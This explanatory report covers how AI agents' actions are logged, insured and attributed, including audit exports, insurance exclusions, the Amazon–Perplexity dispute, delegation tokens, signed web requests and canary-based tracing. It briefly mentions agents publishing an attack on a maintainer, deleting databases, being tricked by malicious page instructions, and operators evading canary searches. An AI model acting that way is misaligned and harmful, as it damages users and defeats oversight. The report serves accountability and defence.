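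A company with all three products would still not have a usable record of a run from the previous spring unless it had turned on logging, copied the records out in time and joined the text to the events.

Some agents had no export of their activity. In early 2026, Anthropic warned business customers on its help pages that its audit logs, compliance interface and data exports didn't include activity in Cowork, an agent that works with files on a user's computer. It advised against using Cowork for regulated work.

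### A bank buys a customer-service agent

Suppose a bank wants an agent that chats with customers, waives small late fees and changes postal addresses. A software company sells the agent and runs the harness on its own servers, using another vendor's model.

The bank worries most about a thief who persuades the agent to change a customer's address and then orders a new card. The customer might not complain for five months. The bank can work back from that complaint to what it should ask for:

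| The bank asks for | The supplier must have built |
|---|---|
| Every chat and tool call, with inputs and results | A harness that saves each call as it happens |
| Proof that an identity check came before the address change | A link from the change to the check that allowed it |
| Refused and repeated attempts | Log entries for calls that never reached the bank |
| The model and instructions in force that day | A dated history of every release |
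| A way to match the run to the bank's own records | A run identifier sent with each request to the bank |
| Two years of records in the bank's own storage | A regular export, with an alarm if it fails |
| Notice of suspected misuse within 24 hours | Monitoring, and a search by customer across runs |

Two years is only an example. The bank's legal record-keeping duties might require longer.

When the complaint arrives, the bank finds the address change in its account system and uses the run identifier to pull up the trace. Suppose the trace shows that the thief failed the identity check twice, started a new chat and passed on the third try. The bank now knows that it owes the customer a refund, and it can ask the supplier why the harness allowed a third attempt. If the bank had relied on a default 30-day retention period, it would have had only the record of the address change.

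During the trial period, the bank's staff could test whether any of this worked by posing as a thief on a dummy account and asking for the complete record by the next day. They would know exactly what they had done, so they would easily notice if the record left out a refusal. A questionnaire wouldn't have shown them this. The test would take a few hours and is probably better evidence than either certificate.

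The model vendor is harder to check because the bank has no contract with it and has to ask the supplier what records the vendor keeps and for how long. If the supplier has agreed to zero-retention terms, the vendor may have no second copy to compare with the harness's record.

A bank has the bargaining power to insist on most of this, and DORA requires EU banks to obtain audit rights from technology suppliers that support critical functions. A firm the size of PocketOS will usually have to accept standard terms, but it can still read the export documentation and run the same test.

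### Do missing records stop purchases?

There is little public evidence that buyers reject AI agents over poor logs. Buyers seldom publish their reasons for rejecting a product, and suppliers have no reason to advertise that they lost a sale this way. Vendor surveys report that worries about governance hold back the use of agents, but many of these vendors sell governance tools. Even if respondents honestly call governance a "barrier", that doesn't show that a particular purchase failed for lack of a log.

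Anthropic's advice about Cowork is better evidence, because the company was discouraging customers from using its own product for work that needed the missing records. The advice doesn't show how many customers followed it.

The history of GSA's clause suggests that suppliers can accept a traceability requirement. Pullin and colleagues report that the March draft drew heavy criticism for its broad scope, its ban on foreign components, the unlimited licence it gave the government and GSA's informal rulemaking. In June, GSA narrowed the scope, softened the ban and limited the licence, but kept the duties to trace agents' steps and preserve logs. Suppliers may have objected less to those duties because they already kept such records, or because a summary is easy to produce.

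## What records do insurers ask for?

A supplier whose agent causes damage may be too small to pay for it, or may have capped its liability at a year's fees. Many companies buy insurance for that reason. Insurers need the agent's records before selling a policy to set a price, after a loss to decide whether the policy covers it, and later to recover money from whoever was at fault.

### Setting a price

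Insurers usually set premiums from past claims, and agents have hardly any. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, say that closed claim histories for agents do not exist yet. They propose to price each run from its trace, with this formula for the insurer's expected payout:

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

The probability of a claim is p, the size of the loss is S, and E means the average over possible losses. The insurer covers the loss above a deductible D, up to a limit C, and the customer bears a share ρ of that amount. The factor v scores how clearly the evidence ties the loss to the agent's actions. If poor records halve v, they also halve the policy's expected payout.

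On a simulated portfolio, this method had an average pricing error of $569, compared with $17,700 for charging every customer of a product the same premium. The test favored the method, because fixed rules calculated the "true" losses from the same traces and customer details that the method used to set prices. On 5,000 real coding runs, the trace-based risk score picked the riskier of two runs about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

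Underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price, can ask simpler questions in the meantime. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking whether the agent carries out decisions or only recommends them, how closely people supervise it, and what incident logs the company keeps. The lead author works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents, and the other authors include staff at the insurers QBE and Generali.

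Trout and colleagues warn that customers often answer questionnaires incorrectly, by mistake or on purpose. They would like model vendors to eventually give insurers data on customers' tool calls and approvals. Customers would find this data harder to embellish because it would come from the vendor's own records.

### Deciding a claim

Suppose a software supplier uses another company's model to build a refund agent for an online furniture shop. Over one weekend, the agent pays hundreds of refunds twice. The supplier may have released a faulty update, the shop may have given the agent a bad instruction, the model may have misread the order history, or a thief may have tricked the agent.

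The cause affects which policy pays, if any. A theft might fall under the shop's crime or cyber policy, and a faulty update under the supplier's technology errors-and-omissions policy, which covers mistakes in its products and services. These policies can overlap. For example, Jones Day (2026) notes that privacy claims over biometric technology may fall under cyber, errors-and-omissions or general liability cover.

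Trout and colleagues want insurers to exclude losses that start with a failure of the underlying model. Three vendors account for over 80% of the business market, so a defect at one could produce thousands of claims at once. To apply that exclusion to the shop, a claims adjuster would have to show that the model was more likely at fault than the supplier's software. The adjuster might rerun the prompts on the model alone, then check the agent's instructions and the data it retrieved. Models are partly random, so the reruns would show how often the model makes the error, but not whether it did so that weekend.

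Trout and colleagues call the exclusion "effectively unenforceable" without logs that allow these checks. They add that even a company with good logs may be unable to prove the cause if the web page that misled the agent has since changed.

### Recovering the money

After paying the shop, the insurer can usually take over the shop's right to claim against the supplier, which lawyers call subrogation. In an invented example, the insurer pays the shop $400,000, the contract caps the supplier's liability at $250,000, and the insurer spends $50,000 on a legal claim only if it can prove its case.

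| | Poor records | Full trace |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the shop | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Chance that the supplier caused the loss | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of proving it, if so | 10% | 80% |
| Recovery after legal costs, if proved | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected recovery | $10,000 | $80,000 |
| Expected net cost of the claim | $390,000 | $320,000 |

The expected recovery with a full trace is 0.5 × 0.8 × $200,000, or $80,000. The trace therefore saves the insurer $70,000 on an average claim of this kind.

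The saving on each policy is much smaller. If one shop in fifty makes such a claim each year, the trace saves the insurer an average of $1,400 per policy, or about 18% of the expected cost of claims. The insurer couldn't reduce the premium by more than that for this reason alone, and a shop might spend more than $1,400 a year keeping the trace.

The saving also depends on the shop's contract with its supplier. Xu and colleagues note that providers often disclaim consequential damages. If the supplier's disclaimer covers the double refunds, the insurer may recover nothing, even with perfect proof. The EU's new product liability rules wouldn't help either, since only natural persons can claim under them.

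### The spread of AI exclusions

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, so they covered a loss involving AI if it met their ordinary terms. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when insurers found they were covering hacking losses they had never priced (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which has no connection with the standards body ISO, drafts the forms that most American general liability insurers build on. In January 2026, it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, describes:

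- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury.
- CG 40 48 removes only the advertising injury cover.
- CG 35 08 applies to products and completed operations.

The forms define generative AI as any machine-learning system "with the ability to create content or responses", such as code, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That definition seems to include any agent that runs on a language model. CG 40 47 excludes harm "arising out of" such a system. The insurance broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that the exclusion may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor.

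The CG 40 47 exclusion could have affected the operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that published an attack on a software maintainer. General liability policies normally cover defamation claims, and the exclusion would probably remove that cover. The exclusion would have made little difference to PocketOS, because standard general liability forms already exclude electronic data from their definition of "property damage". The terms of cyber and errors-and-omissions policies matter more for deleted databases.

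Some insurers have gone further in those other lines. W.R. Berkley wrote an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional services and fiduciaries. It excludes claims arising from anyone's actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI.

Rosanes reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed by April to adopt the standard forms or their own equivalents. By mid-2026, state filings contained 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force across 49 states. Because these are records of filings with regulators, they don't show how many customers' policies contain an exclusion.

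Trout and colleagues estimated that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that, in March, still neither explicitly covered nor excluded it. The lawyer Darryl Smith told Insurance News that the 2026 renewals would give the first real indication of how widely insurers use the new forms.

Exclusions can also give companies a reason to keep worse records. American courts generally require the insurer to prove that an exclusion applies, so an insurer could use a log that shows an agent's part in a loss to deny the claim. But keeping vague logs is risky too, because the company must first show that the loss falls within the policy, and most policies require it to cooperate with the insurer's investigation.

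### Buying specialist cover

A company that loses its cover can try to replace some of it. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes reports that no "admitted" product (one from a state-licensed insurer) replaces what the exclusions remove. Specialist insurers offer policies with limits of up to $50 million, but Trout and colleagues describe these policies as expensive, in short supply and often narrow.

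Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy in 2025 with insurers at Lloyd's of London, including Chaucer. Armilla assesses a model before insuring it, and the policy can pay if the model later performs worse than it did then. To make such a claim, a customer needs measurements of the model's errors over time. A delegation chain would add little, because nobody has to establish who told the model to do what.

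AIUC focuses more directly on what agents do. Its first policy based on its AIUC-1 standard covers ElevenLabs, an AI voice company, for the actions of voice agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*.

Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, wants to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad calls and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer that did this would have its own record of what the agents did and depend less on the client's records.

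### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 has a mandatory accountability control that requires companies to "maintain logs of AI system processes, actions, and model outputs where permitted", so that people can investigate incidents, carry out audits and explain the system's behaviour. myctrl.tools' *Log model activity* (a copy from April 2026) and CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* both contain this wording.

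The two core activities in the April copy are capturing enough detail to investigate an incident and storing the logs with suitable retention periods and access controls. Making the logs tamper-evident is only "supplemental", so a company could apparently get the certificate even if it can rewrite its logs.

AIUC has since added detail about agents. According to a paraphrase of the May version by AERF (2026), a project that promotes its own format for signed records, agent logs should capture tool-call parameters and results, authorisation events, delegation between sub-agents and, where available, reasoning traces. The delegation records go beyond what the EU AI Act requires.

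Auditors check the logging control every 12 months. Typical evidence includes a screenshot of the logging code, the logging settings or sample log entries. AIUC tests the agent's behaviour more thoroughly, running technical tests each quarter. The audit firm Schellman lists hallucinations, data leakage and unsafe tool calls among the risks these tests cover. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, describes a test in which the assessor attempts unauthorised actions and tries to reach restricted data.

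The tests and the screenshot don't show that the company could reconstruct a particular run from five months ago. An auditor could check by asking for the complete record of such a run, as the bank's staff could during their trial.

Another weakness is that AIUC writes the standard, helps applicants fix their gaps, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and offers the insurance. Schellman's independent audit of the evidence reduces this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers have good reason to assess risks honestly because they pay for the losses. That argument is weaker if the company issuing the certificate passes most of the risk to other insurers.

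### Do better logs lower premiums?

AIUC comes closest to requiring agent logs. Its launch announcement, TechIntelPro's *AIUC Launches with $15M to Build AI Confidence Infrastructure* (2025), says the company ties coverage to the results of an audit that includes logging. A customer who failed the logging part would presumably get worse terms or no policy, but the announcement gives no prices.

In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommends that financial firms keep records of inputs and outputs, tool calls and their results, the identities and permissions used, policy decisions, and human approvals. It also advises treating a model's account of its own reasoning as an unverified explanation. A firm that kept all these records could answer most of an adjuster's questions, but the list is advice to regulators, not a condition of any insurance policy.

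Trout and colleagues also write mostly about what insurers should do. They recommend that industry bodies develop model application forms and that insurers charge lower premiums for better safeguards. Their examples of discounts come from older kinds of insurance. Good cyber security can lower premiums by up to 25%, and premiums for nuclear plants can differ by up to about 40%. They give no example of a discount for agent logs.

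None of these sources mentions an insurer that has charged a company less for keeping better agent logs or rejected a claim because logs were missing. Either may have happened without being made public. A company buying cover can still ask which records the insurer would need to pay a claim, and get the answer in writing.

### Will insurance raise standards?

Insurers have improved safety before. In 1894, American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment, and its mark later became almost a requirement for insurance. Trout and colleagues hope that insurers can do the same for agents, and that standards will spread because customers and lenders often insist on insurance.

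Trout and colleagues' evidence from cyber insurance is mixed. In a survey of German businesses, cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured firms, compared with 250% across the economy. Insurers' demands may explain some of the difference, but firms that buy cyber insurance may also have been more careful to begin with. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers reduce harm.

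Insurers also need to know which precautions work, but so far they have seen too few claims to tell whether companies with full traces lose less money than those without. Xu and colleagues add that even an accurate premium only moves the loss from the customer to the insurer, and that reducing the loss requires somebody to stop the agent before it acts.

For an insurer that doubts it can price agents, excluding them is quicker and cheaper than inspecting them, and an insurer that excludes agents has no reason to ask how a company logs them. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Hinton (2026) reports Erin Kenneally's view that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it. Kenneally's company aims to sell underwriters the evidence to price AI, so she has an interest in the problem, but the state filings are consistent with her view.

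Insurance therefore puts little pressure on companies to keep better records at present, unless they want specialist cover. That pressure could grow if insurers required a structured incident report before settling any large claim, as Trout and colleagues recommend, because those reports would supply the missing loss data. The main obstacle may be legal. According to the same paper, insurers and policyholders sometimes hide investigators' findings because they fear creating evidence of negligence.

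## How can a website or service tell whose agent is acting?

A website may not know that a visitor is an agent, let alone whose, whereas an insurer handling a claim usually knows whose agent it is asking about. If a woman gives a shopping agent the password to her account at an online shop, and the agent logs in and buys a kettle, the log shows only the account owner's name, as in the email example.

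If a shop can't tell a customer from her agent and she later denies placing an order, the shop won't know whether a thief placed it, the agent did, or she did and forgot. If a faulty agent starts placing duplicate orders for hundreds of customers, the shop would want to block the agent without locking out the customers, which it can't do if the two look the same. Shops also have a commercial reason to tell agents from people, because agents don't look at adverts.

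### Amazon's case against Perplexity

In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent that can shop for its user. When the user asks for an item on Amazon, the agent takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

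The dispute centres on the user-agent string, a line of text in which a browser or other program identifies itself. A string that disclosed the agent would have let Amazon block it, but Perplexity chose not to use one. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first identified and blocked the agent.

In its complaint, quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork, Amazon argues that agents entering password-protected accounts create risks for customers and must therefore "transparently identify themselves". Perplexity answers that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. In court, Perplexity compared its agent to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. It also called the suit an attempt to suppress a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising,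 as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts.

On 9 March 2026, a federal judge barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had obtained. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused that order about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

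In August, the appeals court threw out the order. Judge Smith (2026) reasoned for the panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the law punishes a person who "accesses" a computer, and that the person here was the user, with the agent as a tool. Perplexity's servers sent instructions to the user's browser but never entered Amazon's servers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others had stressed this point in a brief supporting Perplexity, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The judge also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminals for helping an agent shop.

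Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The suit continued in the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. The complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

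The ruling doesn't give agents a right to hide. Smith limited it to the meaning of "access" on the facts before the court, left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions in other ways, and noted that Amazon can still regulate its store through its terms of service. Treating the user as the one who acted makes sense under a criminal statute, but a log entry that named only the user would be inadequate. If the agent ordered the wrong kettle, the shop would need to know which company's servers had sent the instructions, because that company holds the record of why the agent chose it.

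In September, Amazon blocked a second agent, Meta's AI assistant Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the product (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' passwords. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords and payment details without seeing them. Amazon evidently recognised Muse anyway, so a large company can sometimes spot an agent that doesn't identify itself, though a small shop would probably struggle to.

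### Delegated access, step by step

A customer doesn't have to give an agent her password. OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may read your calendar, lets a person lend part of their access to a piece of software. In the earlier example of a company's email agent, it could work like this:

1. The employee signs in to the company's login server and agrees that the office agent may read customer files and send email.
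2. The login server issues a token, a signed digital pass that lists these permissions and soon expires. The harness keeps the token, and the agent never gets the employee's password.
3. The office agent gives the job to a drafting sub-agent. The harness returns to the login server with the employee's token and a second token that identifies the sub-agent, and asks to exchange them for a new one.
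4. If the company's policy allows the handoff, the login server issues a token that names everyone involved and permits only the sending of email.
5. The mail service checks the login server's signature, the expiry time and the permissions, then sends the email and logs the names.

The third and fourth steps follow OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes many internet standards, published in 2020. The readable part of the final token might look like this:

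```
{
  "iss": "company-login-server",
  "aud": "company-mail-service",
  "sub": "employee-maria",
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "exp": 1796479680,
  "act": {
    "sub": "drafting-subagent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "office-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The first two lines name the server that issued the token and the service that may accept it. The first "sub", short for subject, is Maria, whose authority the agents are using. "Scope" limits the token to sending mail, and "exp" is the expiry time, 14:08 UTC on 5 December 2026, in seconds since 1970.

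The "act" (actor) claim identifies whoever is using Maria's authority now, which is the drafting sub-agent. A second "act" claim nested inside it identifies the previous actor, the office agent. A reader can therefore trace the delegation from Maria to the office agent to the sub-agent.

This is most of what was missing from the two-line log in the email example, but the standard also permits tokens that name only the person, which would bring back the original problem. Under the standard, services should also base access decisions only on the person and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information. The mail service could log that the office agent was part of the chain, but under this rule it shouldn't refuse the email for that reason.

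Relying on the chain also means trusting the login server, because the office agent doesn't sign anything to confirm that it delegated the job. An investigator who doubts the chain has to examine the server's own records. The token also shows that Maria let her agents send email, but not that she wanted this email sent. To establish that, the investigator still needs the instruction and any approval.

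Token exchange is easiest inside one organisation, where every service already trusts the same login server. An outside shop has no particular reason to trust a token from Maria's employer. The IETF has been working on drafts for carrying identity and authority between organisations, but two companies still need to agree in advance whose tokens to accept.

### What the agent protocols require

Many agents reach tools and other agents through two open protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to outside tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, lets agents find and pass tasks to one another. An agent that accepts tasks through A2A publishes an "Agent Card", a file that lists its abilities and the credentials callers need. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, now houses both.

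MCP and A2A are both widely used, so their rules matter more in practice than even an ideal token design. The table covers the November 2025 version of MCP and the published A2A specification.

| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Must callers prove their identity? | No, authorisation is optional | Only if the agent's card asks for it |
| Main rules where authorisation applies | A server must reject tokens meant for another service and must not forward the ones it receives | The receiving agent must check each request against the method on its card |
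| How does the software name itself? | The connecting program reports its own name and version | The card names the receiving agent, and signing the card is optional |
| Must a token name both person and agent? | No | No |
| Must it include the delegation chain? | No | No |

MCP's ban on forwarding tokens improves security because a tool that receives Maria's token can't reuse it elsewhere, but it can also hide whose agent is acting. Suppose an MCP server for customer records receives a request with Maria's token and has to query a separate billing system. If the server uses its own service account, the billing log will show only the server. To keep Maria and her agent in the log, the server has to exchange her token for a new one, which MCP doesn't require.

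A2A has a similar weakness when an agent hands a task to another company's agent. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, observe that such handoffs carry access rights across organisations but lack cryptographically verifiable accountability. A company can add this accountability itself by putting "act" claims in the tokens it uses with either protocol. A product described as "MCP-compatible" may not include these claims.

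NIST has begun to work on the problem. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a paper by Booth and colleagues that proposes a project on applying existing standards such as OAuth to agents. NIST also launched a wider AI Agent Standards Initiative that month to encourage industry standards.

Kurtz and Krawiecka may be optimistic in taking the identity project as a sign that authoritative American standards are coming. The centre mostly builds demonstrations from existing standards and publishes guides to them, and private companies can ignore the guides. A working demonstration would still give buyers something specific to ask for.

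### Signed web requests

Most websites share no login server with an agent's operator, and many pages need no login. In these cases, the user-agent string has long been the usual way for software to identify itself, but it is just text. Any program can copy a well-known agent's string, and an agent can use an ordinary browser's string.

Web Bot Auth replaces this self-description with a digital signature. The operator has a pair of keys: a private key that makes signatures and a public key that anyone can use to check them. A visit to a shop then has four steps:

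1. **Publishing the key.** The operator puts the public key in a file at a standard location on its own web domain.
2. **Signing.** Before the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to sign parts of the request. These include the shop's domain, the time of signing and an expiry time. The software adds the signature and a pointer to the key file.
3. **Looking up the key.** The shop follows the pointer and fetches the public key. It can keep a copy for later visits.
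4. **Verifying.** The shop checks that the signature matches, that it was made for this shop and that it hasn't expired. It then applies its own rules about which agents to admit.

An impostor can copy the whole signed request, but the copy works only at the same shop and only until it expires. The shop can limit reuse further by refusing to accept the same signature twice.

The signature is also a useful second record of the visit, if the shop keeps it. But it protects only the parts of the request that the operator signed. A signature over the shop's domain and the time proves that the operator's software contacted the shop at 14:03, but not that it ordered twelve kettles instead of one. To prove that, the signature would also have to cover the content of the order, which the underlying standard allows but Web Bot Auth doesn't require.

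The signature usually identifies a company. When OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs a request to an online shop, the shop can tell that the request came from OpenAI's service but not which customer was behind it. The shop could block the service or report a problem to OpenAI, which can look up the account. To identify the customer directly, the shop would also need a login or a delegated token.

A valid signature proves that the sender controls a key, but it doesn't show how the sender will behave. A fraudster can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly. An honest operator's agent can also follow a malicious instruction on a web page while its signatures remain valid. Sites therefore still need to judge each key's reputation from past behaviour or from somebody's list of trusted operators. Signatures make reputation possible because a fraudster can't sign as another operator,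 but he can abandon a domain with a bad reputation and register a new one cheaply.

Web Bot Auth uses HTTP Message Signatures, a signature format that has been an IETF standard since 2024. The IETF formed a working group in 2025 to standardise Web Bot Auth too. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, promoted it early and can check the signatures for its customers, so a small shop doesn't have to write any code. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol for shopping agents, announced in October 2025, builds on the same method.

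### One purchase, from instruction to dispute

A signed request can show a shop which service visited it, but a shop that takes money also needs evidence that the customer agreed to pay. Payment systems normally assume that the customer saw the price and pressed a button. When an agent makes the purchase, the customer may have done neither.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, deals with this through "mandates", signed statements of what a customer has authorised. For example, a customer might ask his agent to buy walking boots in size 43 if the price drops to €150 or less while he is away.

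The agent turns his request into an intent mandate, which describes the boots in plain words, sets the price limit and gives an expiry date. He reads it, corrects anything the agent has misunderstood, and signs it with a key on his phone.

Three days later, the agent finds a pair for €139. The shop puts the item, size, price and delivery terms into a cart mandate and signs it, which commits the shop to that offer. The man would sign the cart too if he were present, but he isn't, so the agent has to rely on the intent mandate he signed earlier. The bank and card network receive a third document, the payment mandate, which shows that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present. The bank can use that to decide whether to approve the payment or contact him first.

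The boots arrive and don't fit. When he disputes the charge, the bank can compare the documents:

| What the documents and the parcel show | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|
| Intent says 43, cart says 43, parcel contains 45 | The shop |
| Intent says 43, cart says 45, parcel contains 45 | The agent |
| Intent says 45, and he signed it | The agent misread him, and he missed it |
| Intent gives no size | The documents can't settle it |
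| He denies signing the intent | Whoever had his phone, or his memory |

In the second case, the bank knows that the agent went beyond its instructions, but not why. The shop's page may have been misleading, or the model may have ignored the size. Only the agent's trace could show which. Who pays depends on the card network's rules, consumer law and the contract between the customer and the agent's provider, not on the mandate.

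The limit in the last row also applies to signed requests. A valid signature shows that somebody used the key on his phone, but not who. If the phone requires a fingerprint before signing, it is more likely that he was the one who used it.

Google announced the protocol with more than 60 supporting organisations, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. Support at a launch is much weaker evidence than use, since a company can endorse a protocol long before its checkout accepts a mandate. In the same month, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published a rival protocol that gives an agent a payment token that works only for one seller and up to a set amount. The token limits the damage an agent can do, but it isn't by itself a record of what the customer asked for.

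### How many agents identify themselves?

Many agents could identify themselves but don't. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, found no documentation that 21 of them disclose by default that they are AI. Only seven had a stable, published user-agent string and a published list of the network addresses they use, which together let a site check whether a visitor is the agent it claims to be. The survey found only one agent, ChatGPT's, that signed its requests.

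Missing documentation doesn't prove that an agent hides its identity. The survey covered products as of around the end of 2025, before Muse and several other shopping agents existed. It was also limited to the most prominent products, whose makers have reputations to protect. Small operators who assemble their own agents may well disclose less.

Better technology alone probably won't change this, because disclosure can hurt the agent's maker. A site may block an agent that identifies itself but admit one that passes as an ordinary browser. In Amazon's case, a string identifying Perplexity's agent would have let Amazon block it, and Amazon sells its own shopping assistant. Digital Watch reports that Perplexity describes Amazon's demand as gatekeeping and that critics fear such rules could protect incumbents from competition.

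Amazon's spokesperson answered that other intermediaries accept this bargain, comparing shopping agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair for a company that makes money by connecting buyers with shops. It is weaker for a blind customer whose agent reads pages aloud and clicks for her, since a shop that blocks every declared agent would block her too. Sites that want agents to identify themselves will have to admit at least some of those that do.

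### Finding the owner of an agent that shows no identity

When an agent presents no token or signature, someone may have to search the model vendor's logs to find the account behind it. A victim's description of the damage doesn't show which of the vendor's many sessions to open, so Chocron and colleagues propose placing a "canary", a piece of distinctive content to search for, where the agent will read it.

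The search starts when the victim reports the agent to an authorised party, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. Suppose an agent is harassing people through a shop's support chat. The abuse team replies with a message containing an invented reference code, RMA-7T4Q19, and notes the time. The agent's harness passes the message to the model, so the code appears in the vendor's log. The team then sends the code and a narrow time window to each participating vendor. A vendor that finds a match can warn or suspend the account, or release its details through the proper legal process.

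If the team can't contact the agent, it has to predict where the agent will go next and leave the canary there. If the team guesses wrong, the agent never reads the canary and the search finds nothing, but it doesn't implicate an innocent account.

In tests, the search recovered every exact code that Chocron and colleagues placed in a conversation or in a test server's responses, as long as the operator wasn't filtering the agent's input. Ordinary processing can still lose a code before it reaches the model, for instance when a phone agent mishears it or a browsing agent summarises the page. Codes in the visible text of a web page survived better than those in its hidden parts.

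For cases where the exact wording might not survive, the authors use several broader properties of the content, such as the caller's mood, the topic and the style of the writing. Thousands of sessions might contain an angry caller, but few should contain the same five properties within a few minutes. The vendor runs a classifier over the sessions in the time window and returns those that show enough of the chosen properties. With five properties planted, the tests gave these results:

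| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

Even the small error rates in the last column can produce many false matches. If a vendor had 10,000 conversations in the time window, an error rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 false matches alongside the right one. A stricter setting, with nine properties planted and six required for a match, cuts the error rate to 0.2%, or about 20 false matches, but finds only 79% of the marked conversations. The matches are therefore leads for an investigator to check, and a vendor that suspended every matching account would mostly punish the wrong people.

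A second round with different properties could shorten the list a lot. If the errors in the two rounds were independent, only two or three of the 10,000 innocent conversations would match both times. But the agent would have to stay active long enough for the second round, and accounts with similar content might falsely match in both.

The method is also less reliable against a determined operator. In the hardest conversation test with five properties, recovery fell from 96% to 19%, though planting nine properties raised it to 85%. The method resisted evasion much better on web pages. Chocron and colleagues show that evading the search tends to damage the agent's own work, but they measured that damage at different settings and can't say exactly how much accompanies each lost match.

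The tests used synthetic conversations, archived web pages and a purpose-built hacking exercise. In the web page and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. None of the tests used a vendor's live logs, where several real users might be arguing with a shop about the same late parcel.

Some victims wouldn't need to plant a canary, because any passage the agent read can serve as an exact canary if it is long enough and appears in no other session in the window. The text Scott Shambaugh wrote to reject the MJ Rathbun agent's code might have worked, if the vendor still had the log. This matters because many victims learn what happened only after the agent has gone, when it is too late to plant a canary.

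The method also depends on the vendor handling requests honestly and confidentially. It doesn't work for agents on self-hosted models, because no vendor logs their activity, and more capable agents will run this way as freely downloadable models improve. To trace these agents, investigators would have to follow payments, domain registrations and network addresses, as they do with human intruders.

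### Would mandatory identity end anonymous use?

People have good reasons to use the web without giving their names. Someone might ask an agent to read about an illness, look for a lawyer before a divorce or collect evidence against an employer. If people increasingly used the web through agents, and every agent had to name its user to every site, sites could record who did much of the reading that is now anonymous.

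A site can learn that a visitor is an agent without learning whose it is. Web Bot Auth already works this way for large services, since thousands of customers share the service's signature. But when a person runs a home-made agent from a personal domain, the key identifies that person on every site the agent visits. Using a different key for each site would make the visits harder to link, but would also prevent the agent from building a reputation that carries over between sites.

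Another approach is anonymous credentials, in which a trusted issuer checks a user once and hands out tokens that prove the check took place, but the site can't connect a token to the user or to other visits. The IETF published a standard of this kind, Privacy Pass, in 2024. A site could use such tokens to admit agents with a verified person behind them and to limit how many requests each person's agents make. But if one of these agents did serious harm, nobody could trace the token to the person.

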